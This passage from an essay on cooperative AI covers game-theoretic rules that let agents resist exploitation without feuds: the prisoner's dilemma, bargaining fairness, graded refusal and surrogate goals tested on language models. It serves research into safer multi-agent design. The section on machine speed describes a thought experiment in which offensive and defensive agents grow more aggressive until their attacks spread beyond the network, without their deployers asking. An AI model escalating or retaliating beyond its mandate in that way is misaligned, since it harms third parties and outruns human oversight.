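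The spiral stems from what Jervis and others call the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. Jervis argues that it is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when others can't tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. The RAND study gives an example from the political scientist Barry Posen. In a conventional war in Europe, NATO would have wanted to suppress Soviet air-defence radars and attack Soviet missile submarines. Doing so would also have weakened the Soviet Union's ability to survive a nuclear first strike, which might have tempted its leaders to use their nuclear weapons before they lost them.

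An agent can reduce the dilemma by choosing defences that can't hurt anyone. If the forecaster's agent locks its own jobs, the studio's agent has no new reason to treat it as a threat. If the forecaster's agent instead obtains the power to cancel other firms' jobs, just in case, the studio's agent can't tell whether this power is for defence or attack.

It is hard to tell which model applies, because fear and greed can lead to the same harmful act. How the opponent reacts to the victim's response is better evidence than the act itself.

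| What the victim observes | If the opponent is afraid | If the opponent wants to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to a small, reversible concession | It makes a concession in return | It takes the benefit and continues |
| Timing of harmful acts | They follow the victim's threats or new powers | They come when the victim is unprotected |
| Reaction to a purely defensive lock | It carries on as normal | It tries another way in or picks another target |
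| Reaction to an offer of shared logs and equal limits | It accepts, since the limits protect it too | It refuses, or accepts and evades them |

None of these signs is conclusive. An exploiter that expects a long relationship may return small favours to win a larger one, so a low-stakes test may not reveal how it behaves when more is at stake. A frightened agent may refuse to share logs because they would show where it is vulnerable. The RAND researchers note a similar problem in the Cold War, when Soviet leaders could hardly have told the West that a conventional war might leave them exposed to a nuclear first strike. The evidence is more useful if the victim repeats the test and changes one thing at a time. If cancellations fall each time the victim makes a reassuring move and rise each time it makes a threat, the two are probably in a spiral.

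Studies of people don't provide a general rule for how opponents react to aggression. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* suggests that earlier findings conflict partly because people differ in how far they can raise their capacity to coerce. Laboratory experiments often hold this capacity fixed, but outside the laboratory the weaker party in a quarrel may fetch a weapon. An AI agent that can acquire new permissions, tools or copies of itself is closer to the situation outside the laboratory, so its opponent should not assume that a show of strength will end the conflict.

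Retaliation has to be strong enough to deter attacks but not so strong that it causes escalation. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, an exploiter gains 2 points in a round and its victim loses 3. Suppose the victim overestimates its loss by 20%, as 3.6 points, and returns only 65% of that to avoid a spiral of retaliation. If the victim detects every attack, the attacker loses 2.34 points each time, which is more than it gains. If the victim detects only four attacks in five, the average penalty falls to about 1.9 points, and attacking becomes worthwhile. Returning the full 3.6 points would still deter the attacker at that detection rate, but it would also feed a spiral with an opponent that was only afraid. The victim can ease this trade-off without retaliating more harshly by improving its detection or reducing what an attacker gains.

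### What machine speed adds

In a 2025 essay, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describe how AI agents could escalate a conflict even if neither state asked them to. One state deploys an agent to attack computer networks, and another deploys an agent to defend them. The offensive agent learns that more complex and aggressive attacks get it further into the target network. The defensive agent learns that active defence, which means acting against the attacker as well as blocking it, protects the network better than passive defence. Each becomes more aggressive because that helps it do its task, until both are carrying out attacks with consequences outside the network.

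The scenario is a thought experiment. The researchers' historical example of fast machine interaction is the 2010 "flash crash", in which escalating interactions between high-frequency trading programs contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market. The researchers put the cost of the crash at about $1 trillion. The trading programs were not attacking one another, so the crash is evidence that automated systems can quickly amplify each other's actions, but not that defensive agents will start a feud.

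In the illustrative model, whether harm grows depends only on r × p, but speed affects how much can happen before a person notices. With a growth factor of 1.2, the owners have almost four days before the harm doubles if the agents make one exchange a day, which is enough time to telephone each other, but less than four seconds if they make one a second. After a minute at that speed, the formula gives a blow about 56,000 times the size of the first, although in practice there would be nothing left to damage long before then. The operators of the missile-defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003 also had a minute to intervene but didn't.

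If r × p is below 1, faster exchanges reduce the harm sooner. When r × p is 0.96, the harm falls to about 9% of its initial level within the same minute. But a fast agent needs a wider safety margin, because it may complete dozens of exchanges before anyone discovers that its estimate of p was too low.

Speed also leaves less time to find out what the other side meant. The RAND researchers left arms races out of their study partly because these usually unfold slowly enough for governments to make deliberate decisions. They also observe that a force can cross thresholds faster when technology lets it fight with more speed, range and lethality. The studio's engineers might need an hour to find the faulty clean-up rule that canceled the forecasting job. If the forecaster's agent retaliates in the first second, it acts before they can find the fault and show that retaliation is pointless.

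Developers can restore some of the delay. They already use what the SIPRI researchers call "circuit breakers", which bring in a person when an agent's behaviour crosses a set threshold. But these safeguards usually cover only one company's agents, and developers don't yet routinely test what happens when their agents meet another company's. A breaker on the forecaster's side would also have to track the whole exchange, because each response could look modest compared with the one before it. An agent can reasonably lock its own jobs at machine speed, since a mistaken lock does little harm and is easy to undo. It has much less reason to act that fast when its response would damage someone else.

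## Which rules of response resist exploitation without starting a feud?

The best-known rule is tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It became famous by winning two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Anatol Rapoport submitted it. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second had 63 rules. Every rule played every other rule, a copy of itself and a rule that moved at random.

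Tit for tat succeeded even though it can never outscore its opponent, as Kraines and Kraines (1993) point out in *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov*. Over 151 rounds, the average game length in the second tournament, a constant defector beats tit for tat by 155 points to 150, but two tit for tat players get 453 each. The constant defector therefore wins its games but ends up with a poor average score.

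Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to five properties: it never defects first, retaliates when the other player defects, returns to cooperation when the other player does, doesn't try to outscore its partner, and is easy to understand. The other entries also helped it win. Entrants to the second tournament already knew that tit for tat had won the first, and many designed their rules to get along with it. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, got the surviving code working again and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate rule by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The players cooperated on 75% of moves.

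### How one error starts a feud

Axelrod's tournaments had no noise (errors in carrying out a move or in observing the other side's). The table follows an example from *Include noise*, a page in the manual for Axelrod-Python, a program for running such tournaments. Both players use tit for tat, and they cooperate until an error in round 4.

| Round | Player A | Player B | Points (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
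| 3 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 4 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 6 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 7 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 8 | Defects | Defects by mistake | 1, 1 |
| 9 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 |

In round 5, B copies A's mistake while A copies B's earlier cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points per round. Neither player meant to defect first, but each is always responding to a real defection. The second error, in round 8, makes things worse by locking them into mutual defection. If A had instead made the error in that round, by cooperating when it should have defected, the feud would have ended.

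In the long run, the damage doesn't depend on how rare errors are. An error during mutual cooperation leads to alternating defections, and so does an error during mutual defection. An error during alternation is equally likely to lead to either of the other two states. The pair therefore spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection, which gives each player an average of

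¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

When two tit-for-tat players occasionally make mistakes, their average score per round eventually falls from 3 to 2.25, which is what they would get by tossing coins. The error rate affects only how quickly this happens. If 1% of moves go wrong, each player has about a 68% chance of cooperating in round 50 and about a 57% chance in round 100.

### Forgiving some defections

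Generous tit for tat forgives each defection with some probability. It was the most successful rule in Rand and colleagues' model of costly punishment. Per Molander analysed the idea in 1985. According to Grim, a philosopher who has worked on the same game, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1992 that this rule, rather than tit for tat, prevails in a population where errors occur at random and successful rules spread.

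The rule mustn't forgive so often that defecting pays. An opponent that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains T − R, or 2 points. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − g, which costs the opponent R − S, or 3 points. The opponent gains nothing overall if

T − R ≤ (1 − g)(R − S), so g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3.

An opponent that always defects gets T when the generous player forgives and P when it doesn't. It does no better than a cooperator if

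gT + (1 − g)P ≤ R, so g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2.

The highest safe value of g is the smaller of the two, which is one third with these payoffs. This assumes that players value the next round as much as the current one. At δ = 0.9, the limit falls to about 0.26, because the opponent's gain comes a round before the punishment.

At g = 1/3, a constant defector averages about 2.33 points per round against a generous player, less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. Against plain tit for tat, both players would get 1 in the long run. The generous player averages about 0.67, so generosity lowers its user's score by about 0.33 per round and raises the defector's by about 1.33. An exploiter that can choose its victims will therefore prefer generous ones.

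In return, feuds end quickly. When two generous players meet, an error leads to two retaliatory defections on average, and with 1% noise each player averages about 2.97 points. One generous player is enough to get most of this benefit. Against a plain tit for tat player at the same noise level, it averages about 2.92, compared with 2.25 when both play plain tit for tat. If every opponent either plays tit for tat or always defects, a generous player outscores a plain tit for tat player when more than about a third of opponents play tit for tat.

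Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposes forgiving only as many defections as errors could plausibly explain. Suppose the agent has cooperated N times, the opponent has responded with D defections, and errors occur at rate e. The agent calculates

z = (D − eN) / max(1, √(e(1 − e)N)).

The numerator is the number of defections beyond what errors should produce, and the denominator measures how much that number would vary by chance. The agent plays tit for tat until N reaches 5. After that, it cooperates as long as z is below 2 and otherwise plays tit for tat. At 1% noise, 400 rounds of cooperation should produce about 4 errors, and the agent forgives up to 7 defections. In 10,000 rounds, it expects about 100 errors and forgives up to 119 defections. An exploiter that knows the formula can add a few defections without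 retaliation, but they make up a shrinking share of the total as the rounds increase. Generous tit for tat, by contrast, forgives a third of all defections however long the exploitation lasts.

Hutter's rule outscored generous tit for tat against a library of 239 rules, especially when noise was high. But using it requires knowing the error rate, and it counts defections without weighting them by the harm they do.

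### Apologies, switching and longer punishments

A player using contrite tit for tat keeps track of who is at fault. A player that defects without justification loses its good standing, and its partner may then defect without losing its own. The offender accepts this punishment by cooperating, which restores its standing, and both then cooperate. After A's mistake in round 4, B would defect in round 5 while A cooperated, and the feud would be over by round 6. Each player would lose only 1 point compared with uninterrupted cooperation. Farrell and Maskin's punishment for the prisoner's dilemma has the same form. A constant defector never accepts its punishment, so it gets no more than it would against plain tit for tat.

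Contrition works only if both players agree about who did what. If B mistakenly thinks A defected, B will punish A, and A will see an unprovoked attack. Herrera, a political scientist who studies conflicting accounts of the past, notes that a contrite player who blames the other side waits for an apology that may never come, and both can get stuck defecting. The studio's agent would be in this position if a faulty clean-up rule had cancelled the forecasting job and left no record. Logs that both agents trust would let them use contrition more safely. Without such logs, at least one agent must be willing to resume cooperating even though it believes the other started the conflict.

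Under win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, a player repeats its last move if it scored 3 or 5 and switches if it scored 0 or 1, regardless of who was to blame. After a mistaken defection, the offender scores 5 and defects again, while its partner scores 0 and switches to defection. Both then score 1 and switch to cooperation. Two players using this rule recover as quickly as two contrite players, and they need no shared history.

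Against a constant defector, however, win-stay lose-shift keeps switching between cooperation and defection, because neither scores well. It averages 0.5 points per round. The defector averages 3, the same as it would get by cooperating, so the rule doesn't deter exploitation. The rule can also exploit others, which an agent meant to give weight to their interests shouldn't do. If it accidentally defects against a partner that always cooperates, it scores 5 points and keeps defecting until another error interrupts it.

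The "gradual" rule, which Bruno Beaufils, Jean-Paul Delahaye and Philippe Mathieu introduced in 1996, makes punishments longer for repeat offenders. It defects once after the opponent's first defection, twice after the second, and so on. After each punishment, it cooperates twice to give the opponent a chance to make peace. In *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mathieu and Delahaye tested it in a competition among 62 rules in which successful rules multiplied from one generation to the next. The three winners were gradual, the grim trigger, and a rule that switches among several responses.

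The grim trigger could do so well because the competition had no noise. Noise would also hurt gradual, which counts every past offence when it sets a punishment. In a game of 1,000 rounds with 1% noise, a well-meaning partner will make about ten errors. Punishing them takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 rounds, even if the partner never retaliates. The tenth error does no more harm than the first but leads to a punishment ten times as long, which is hard to reconcile with a limit based on the injury suffered. A designer could reduce this problem by letting old offences expire.

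### Noisy tournaments

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) tested generosity, contrition and win-stay lose-shift against the 63 rules from Axelrod's second tournament, with errors in 1% of moves. The generous and contrite versions of tit for tat did well, and win-stay lose-shift did poorly. Generosity was highly effective against players that hadn't adapted to noise. Contrition did even better when the others had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation.

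When Knight and colleagues added the same amount of noise to their rerun, plain tit for tat fell from first place to 28th, and the overall cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%. A rule that had come 47th in the original tournament won. Borufsen's rule, which had been a close rival to tit for tat, stayed in the top ten. It plays much like tit for tat but can break out of alternating and mutual defection. Every 25 rounds, it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated and switches to defection if the opponent looks random or very uncooperative.

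The noisy rerun is weaker evidence for generosity than Wu and Axelrod's result. Rules that cooperated less than their opponents tended to do better, and the winner cooperated on 61% of moves, compared with 70% for tit for tat. But Knight and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't entirely fair, since many entrants would have built in forgiveness if they had known that moves could go wrong.

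### Extortion and generosity

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described a family of rules called zero-determinant strategies. A player using one can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. The player does this by setting its probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

Some of these rules are extortionate. For example, a player can ensure that its own gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always three times its opponent's:

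own score − 1 = 3 × (opponent's score − 1).

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an extortioner can cooperate with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting the other player, and 0 after mutual defection. If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner averages about 3.73 and the opponent about 1.91. The opponent can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. An opponent that cares only about its own score, and can't get the extortioner to change, does best by always cooperating.

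Tit for tat doesn't give in. Its long-run average equals its opponent's, and the relation above allows equal scores only if both are 1. The tit for tat player therefore scores about 0.91 points less per round than it would by giving in, but the extortioner also gets only 1, much less than the 3 it could have had from cooperation. Generous tit for tat with g = 1/3 gets about 1.54 and the extortioner about 2.62, also below 3. In both cases, an extortioner that can adapt has a reason to stop.

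Extortion has done poorly when many rules compete. Two extortioners get only 1 point each when they play each other. Mathieu and Delahaye found that Press and Dyson's rules were generally weak competitors. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) cites a tournament of more than 200 rules in which no zero-determinant strategy reached the top places.

Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin studied a generous kind of zero-determinant strategy. Instead of claiming a larger share of the gains, the player accepts a larger share of any loss compared with mutual cooperation. One version ensures that

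3 − own score = 2 × (3 − opponent's score).

No opponent can average more than 3 against this rule. If one did, the equation would put the generous player above 3 as well, but the two averages can't add up to more than 6. So an opponent can't score higher by exploiting the generous player than by cooperating. In evolving populations, generous strategies of this kind do well, while extortion succeeds only if the population is very small.

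This version always cooperates after mutual cooperation or after exploiting its partner. It cooperates with probability 1/8 after being exploited and 1/4 after mutual defection. Knight and colleagues ran a tournament without noise in which they added this rule and others from an earlier tournament by Stewart and Plotkin to Axelrod's field. It came first with an average score of 2.83, narrowly ahead of generous tit for tat in third place (2.82) and plain tit for tat in fourth (2.81).

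The table compares these rules on the two dangers a cooperative agent faces. The averages are for long games in the standard prisoner's dilemma and leave out noise after the first error.

| Rule | After one error between two copies | Constant defector's average | User's average against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Alternating defections with no end | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit for tat (g = 1/3) | Two retaliations on average | 2.33 | 0.67 |
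| Contrite tit for tat | One retaliation, if both agree who erred | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | 3 | 0.5 |
| Generous zero-determinant rule | Seven retaliations on average | 1.89 | 0.78 |

The generous zero-determinant rule gives less away to a constant defector than generous tit for tat does, but its feuds last longer. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, describes the same trade-off more generally. The rules that cope best with noise tend to be the most forgiving, which also makes them easier to exploit. In the table, contrition avoids this trade-off only because it uses extra information about who was at fault.

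### Matching degrees of cooperation

All of these rules choose between two moves, but the forecaster's agent can lend one machine or twenty. Baumann proposes a version of tit for tat for cases like this. The other player's conduct reflects some weight, β, on the agent's payoff. The agent can't observe β, so it estimates it and chooses α, its own weight on the other player's payoff, accordingly:

α = β̂ + ε,

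where β̂ is the estimate and ε is a small allowance that gives the other player the benefit of the doubt. Baumann calls this "gradual tit for tat", though it has nothing to do with the rule of ever-longer punishments.

One way to estimate β is to start with a probability for each possible value and update these probabilities after every action a that the other player takes:

new P(β) = P(a given β) × old P(β) / total,

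where the total is the sum (or integral) of the top line over all values of β, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the forecaster's agent thinks that the studio's agent is equally likely to be considerate (β = 0.8) or selfish (β = 0.1). It expects a considerate agent to lend a machine on 90% of the nights it is asked and a selfish one on 20%. Its first estimate of β is the average, 0.45. If the studio's agent refuses a request, the probability that it is considerate falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%, and the estimate falls to 0.18. If it lends a machine the next night, the probability rises to 36% and the estimate to 0.35. With an allowance of 0.05, the forecaster's α goes from 0.50 to 0.23 and then to 0.40. The forecaster's agent becomes less helpful after a refusal but doesn't stop cooperating.

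It is hard to know how likely each type is to take each action. Baumann warns that an agent that misunderstands its environment, or how the other player sees it, may mistake cooperation for defection. If the two are in symmetric positions and can see everything relevant, the agent can ask what it would do itself at each level of β. Alternatively, it can keep a running average of its own payoffs and work out which β would have produced them. This doesn't require observing the other player's actions, but the agent could blame the studio for losses caused by a broken machine.

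The allowance also has to be larger than the usual underestimate to keep cooperation from declining. Two agents that each underestimate the other's β by 0.1 and add only 0.05 will become less cooperative with every exchange, much as two agents that overestimate harm can escalate a feud. Similarly, in an experiment with people, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (*How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*) found that noise reduced cooperation when a partner followed strict tit for tat, and that a more generous partner could counteract this.

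But too large an allowance makes the agent exploitable. Against a constant defector in the standard game, β̂ falls towards 0 and α falls towards ε. An agent that judges each round separately will keep cooperating with the defector if ε is above one quarter, the same threshold as for a fixed α.

Judging each round separately causes another problem when the choice is all-or-nothing. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 points and gives the other player 3, so cooperating is worthwhile only if α is above two-thirds. An agent with α = 0.5 would therefore cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, which is the reverse of tit for tat. To avoid this, the agent has to consider how its policy affects later rounds, or use the rule only where it can vary how much it helps.

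Baumann proposed the rule but did not test it. He left for future work both testing it against cooperators, defectors, ordinary learning agents and copies of itself, and working out when two agents using it would settle into cooperation.

### What these rules can't do

No rule can get the highest possible score against every opponent. Mathieu and Delahaye show that the first move already makes this impossible. The best first move is to defect against a constant defector but to cooperate against a grim trigger player, and a player can't tell which one it faces before the game starts.

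A rule's ranking depends on the opponents it meets. When Knight and colleagues ran a tournament of 272 rules without noise, tit for tat came 57th and Borufsen's rule 16th. Most of the top places went to rules trained by computer, which seemed to gain partly by exploiting weaker opponents, so a high score alone isn't a good reason to copy them when designing a cooperative agent. Hutter suggests other tests, such as whether a rule cooperates reliably with its own copies and whether an opponent's best response to it is to cooperate. The first test is especially relevant to an AI model that runs as many copies, since an error between two copies could otherwise start a feud within the system.

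Opponents may also work together. In a 2004 tournament with 233 entries, a team from Southampton University won by submitting a group of colluding programs. In group entries of this kind, most programs sacrifice their own scores by cooperating with a chosen leader and defecting against everyone else. A rule that tracks only its current opponent's moves would treat each of these programs as a separate defector. It could limit its losses to each one, but lowering their scores wouldn't deter them, because they are designed to sacrifice those scores.

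These rules also need a next round in which to respond. If the studio's agent deletes the only copy of the forecaster's archive and then leaves the cluster, neither forgiveness nor retaliation will bring the data back.

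## How should an agent answer unfair demands and threats?

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players know what it means to cooperate. In a bargaining problem, however, several outcomes are efficient, meaning that neither side could do better without the other doing worse, and each side prefers a different one. An agent may therefore refuse a deal it thinks is unfair, while the other side thinks the deal is fair and takes the refusal for hostility.

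Suppose the forecaster and the studio have 12 spare machines to share each night. A machine is worth one point to whichever firm uses it, but the studio can use at most six. If the firms can't agree, the machines stand idle and both get nothing. Two well-known rules divide the machines differently:

- The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. Six machines each gives 6 × 6 = 36, more than any other split.
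- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. The forecaster could use 12 machines and the studio six, so each gets two-thirds of that, or eight and four.

Both rules are impartial, and neither depends on the units in which each side measures its gains. If the studio could use all 12 machines, both would recommend six each. When the studio's limit drops to six, the Nash solution stays the same, on the principle that losing options nobody chose shouldn't change the result. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution changes because the most the studio could get has halved. Either view is reasonable, but if the forecaster's agent insists on eight machines and the studio's agent insists on six, their demands add up to 14 machines when only 12 exist.

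In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues tested how learning agents handle this problem by training them separately and then pairing them. In games with one obvious cooperative outcome, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the pairs usually cooperated. In games with several cooperative outcomes, they did slightly worse if they had learned the same standard of fairness and much worse if they had learned different ones.

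In one of these games, two players score only if they choose the same option. The first option gives one player 4 points and the other 1, and the second gives each player 2. The first has the higher total, while the second is better for the worse-off player. The Nash bargaining solution is to toss a coin between them, which gives the players averages of 3 and 1.5 points. If the players hold out for different options, neither scores.

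In another game, agents that punished defection sometimes punished a partner that was only following a different impartial standard, so a disagreement about fairness can start a feud, as noise can. Stastny and colleagues reduced the problem by giving agents a list of acceptable standards. If the partner seemed to be following a different standard, the agent picked again from its list and punished only what it still judged to be defection. This greatly improved cooperation when the two agents' lists overlapped. But an agent that accepts two standards ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. The experiments also assumed that each agent knew the other's payoffs, which real agents often won't know.

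### Compromising without rewarding greed

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to be flexible without inviting exploitation. His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma between agents that can predict each other's policies and make binding agreements. The payoffs are the usual ones, except that mutual defection gives each player 2 points per round instead of 1.

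| Arrangement over four rounds | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 12 | 12 |
| The second agent defects once | 9 | 14 |
| Both always defect | 8 | 8 |

Suppose the second agent offers only the 9–14 deal and will otherwise defect throughout. The first agent would gain a point by accepting. But Yudkowsky argues that it should refuse, because if others know that it accepts such deals, they will have no reason to offer it 12.

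The second agent may instead sincerely believe that 11 for the first agent and 13 for itself is fair. (These figures are rough, since with these payoffs the second agent can get at most about 12.7 if the first gets 11.) Accepting that split would still reward agents for adopting self-serving ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky's solution is for the first agent to accept something like 10 for itself and 11 for the second. Both agents do better than they would by defecting throughout, but the second gets less than the 12 it could have had by agreeing to equal shares.

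His rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also ends up worse off than under the bargain you consider fair. An agent could prepare a list of fallback offers, such as 100–100, then 98–99, then 96–98, where each step reduces both sides' payoffs but the agent loses more. The other agent prepares its own list, and they look for a deal that both accept. When setting the penalty, an agent has to consider the other side's alternatives. For example, selling a customer half as many goods at an unfairly low price doesn't penalize the customer if they can get the same offer next door.

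One commenter suggested removing the penalty and giving each agent what the other considers its fair share. In the example, the agents would get 11 and 12 instead of 10 and 11. But the second agent would get 12 whether it asked for 12 or 13, so it would lose nothing by overreaching. Another commenter objected that "pirates", agents that break ties by choosing what is worst for the other side, would then always overreach. Even a tiny penalty would stop them. Yudkowsky added that if overreaching carries no penalty, a few exploitable agents in the population are enough to make it worthwhile. Between two honest agents, however, the penalty only reduces what they get, so a lower one makes sense when they have good reason to trust each other.

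Others objected that two agents' utilities have no common scale, so equal numbers don't show that a deal is fair. Yudkowsky accepted this. An agent needs its own standard of fairness before it can use his rule, which covers only how to deal with agents who have a different one. A commenter recommended the Nash solution as the only reasonable standard that doesn't depend on how utilities are scaled, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't depend on that either.

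*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes the idea. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The procedure picks an efficient outcome from those in every player's fair set. To guarantee that the sets overlap, each player must have a response it considers fair whatever the others do, and small changes in the others' behaviour must not force a sudden jump in that response.

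In one example, each player gets 1 if both always cooperate. But each thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every point its own payoff falls below 1.1, it wants the other's payoff to fall 0.1 below 0.8. Two such players end up cooperating about 77% of the time and getting 0.77 each. A player with these demands would also get 0.77 with a partner that only wanted equal payoffs, but would get 1 if it wanted equal payoffs too.

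### Refusing some of the time

Another comment on Yudkowsky's post suggested accepting unfair offers only with some probability. The first agent could accept 11–13 with 80% probability and otherwise defect throughout. The second agent would then average 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as from the fair deal. If the first agent accepts slightly less often, the second does worse by making the unfair offer than by making the fair one.

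The arithmetic is simpler when one agent proposes how to divide 10 units and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks 5 units each is fair. An offer of x leaves the proposer 10 − x, so the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/(10 − x).

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
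| 5 | 5 | Certain | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | Just under 5/6 (83%) | Just under 5 | About 3.3 |
| 3 | 7 | Just under 5/7 (71%) | Just under 5 | About 2.1 |
| 1 | 9 | Just under 5/9 (56%) | Just under 5 | About 0.6 |

The proposer can't raise its average above 5 by offering less. The worse the offer, the further below 5 the responder should keep that average. The responder doesn't need to know whether a low offer is greedy or sincere, because the same response suits both.

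A responder that rejected every offer below 5 would also deter greed, but it would lose every deal with a proposer that honestly thought 4 was fair. With graded refusal, about five in six of these deals succeed. Similarly, if the studio's agent thinks six machines each is fair and the forecaster's agent offers it four, the studio's agent should accept just under three-quarters of the time.

More generally, let F be what the proposer would get from the fair deal, D what it would get from its demand, and d what it would get without a deal. The responder should accept with a probability just below

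(F − d)/(D − d).

To use this formula, the responder has to know the proposer's payoffs at least roughly. Its refusal also has to be final. Otherwise, a proposer could offer 1 first and then 5 if refused, for an average of about 5/9 × 9 + 4/9 × 5 = 7.2. But a ban on new offers would also block a proposer that had learned something and wanted to make a better offer in good faith, and the responder may not be able to tell the two kinds of proposer apart.

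Graded refusal doesn't settle the underlying disagreement either, so two honest agents with different fixed standards will keep losing some deals. If one of them changes its standard whenever it gets too many refusals, others can exploit it by refusing more often.

### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

A hard bargainer walks away if it doesn't get its terms, while someone who makes a threat promises to do harm that they would otherwise have no interest in doing. The studio's agent is driving a hard bargain if it won't lend machines without getting four in return. If it demands four machines and says it will otherwise flood the forecaster's queue with junk jobs, it is making a threat.

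A useful test of a response is whether the agent would still want to carry it out if doing so couldn't influence the other side. A lender that repossesses a house after missed payments passes this test because it wants its money back. So does a victim that stops cooperating with an exploiter. Punishment that also harms the punisher fails the test, even when the aim is self-defence.

A defensive threat differs from extortion in the demand. A defender wants the other side to stop doing harm, while an extortionist wants something it has no right to. Agents that disagree about who has a right to the machines may therefore each see the other as the extortionist.

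Yudkowsky's 2013 rule excludes giving in to blackmail, while the formula for graded refusal allows it occasionally. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraudulent company, ScamCo, that demands a fee from a restaurant owner, David, and threatens to spread damaging rumours if he doesn't pay. Suppose the fee is $100, and spreading the rumours would cost ScamCo $20 and David $500. ScamCo would get nothing by leaving David alone, so F = 0, D = 100 and d = −20. David's agent can pay with a probability of just under one in six (20/120) without making the threat profitable. If the rumours cost ScamCo almost nothing to spread, the safe probability is close to zero.

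But the policy only deters a threatener that understands and believes it. If ScamCo wrongly expects David to give in, it may carry out the threat, and David would then lose $500.

### Directing threats at something harmless

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent to draw threats away from what the owner cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann named it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) and described the surrogate as a "honeypot".

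David could have his agent take a threat to burn $20 of ScamCo's own money as seriously as a threat to spend $20 on rumours. Either threat would then cost ScamCo the same to carry out and be equally likely to get the fee, so ScamCo would have no more reason to make threats than before. If David's agent pays 10% of the time, ScamCo loses an average of $8 per threat either way. But if ScamCo threatens to burn the money instead of spreading rumours, David's average loss per threat falls from $460 to $10, because the burnt money doesn't hurt him.

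Several conditions have to hold:

- The surrogate threat has to cost the threatener as much as the original. If it costs less, it invites more threats. If it costs more, the threatener will prefer the original.
- The agent has to take both threats equally seriously, and the threatener has to believe this.
- The threatener has to want the concession. A spiteful agent that wants to hurt David gains nothing from burning its own money.

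Even if carrying out either threat would be equally bad for the threatener, it has no reason to prefer threatening the surrogate. David's agent could encourage it to switch by giving in slightly less often to the original threat, but this would change how the agent treats threateners that ignore the surrogate. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) notes that it is also hard to make the two threats equally bad for the threatener, because the threatener may be the only one who knows how each action would affect its reputation or how third parties would react. For example, spreading rumours might bring a lawsuit, while burning money wouldn't.

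Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal in 101 scenarios like David's. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are old by 2026 standards. Telling a model to adopt the goal worked poorly, but a three-step method worked much better. The model first decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat, rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and then responded to the rewritten version in a fresh context that didn't mention surrogate goals. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked about as well.

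The three-step method had fewer side effects than fine-tuning. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but no one had made a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. In early tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones, and the researchers had to add instructions to prevent this. They measured only how the target responded, so the study doesn't show whether a threatener would choose the surrogate threat.

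### Making conflict cheaper without making it more likely

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off no matter how they would have played the original. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the general idea for games in which people send representatives to play for them. In its example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert and fear a war if both insist on annexing it.

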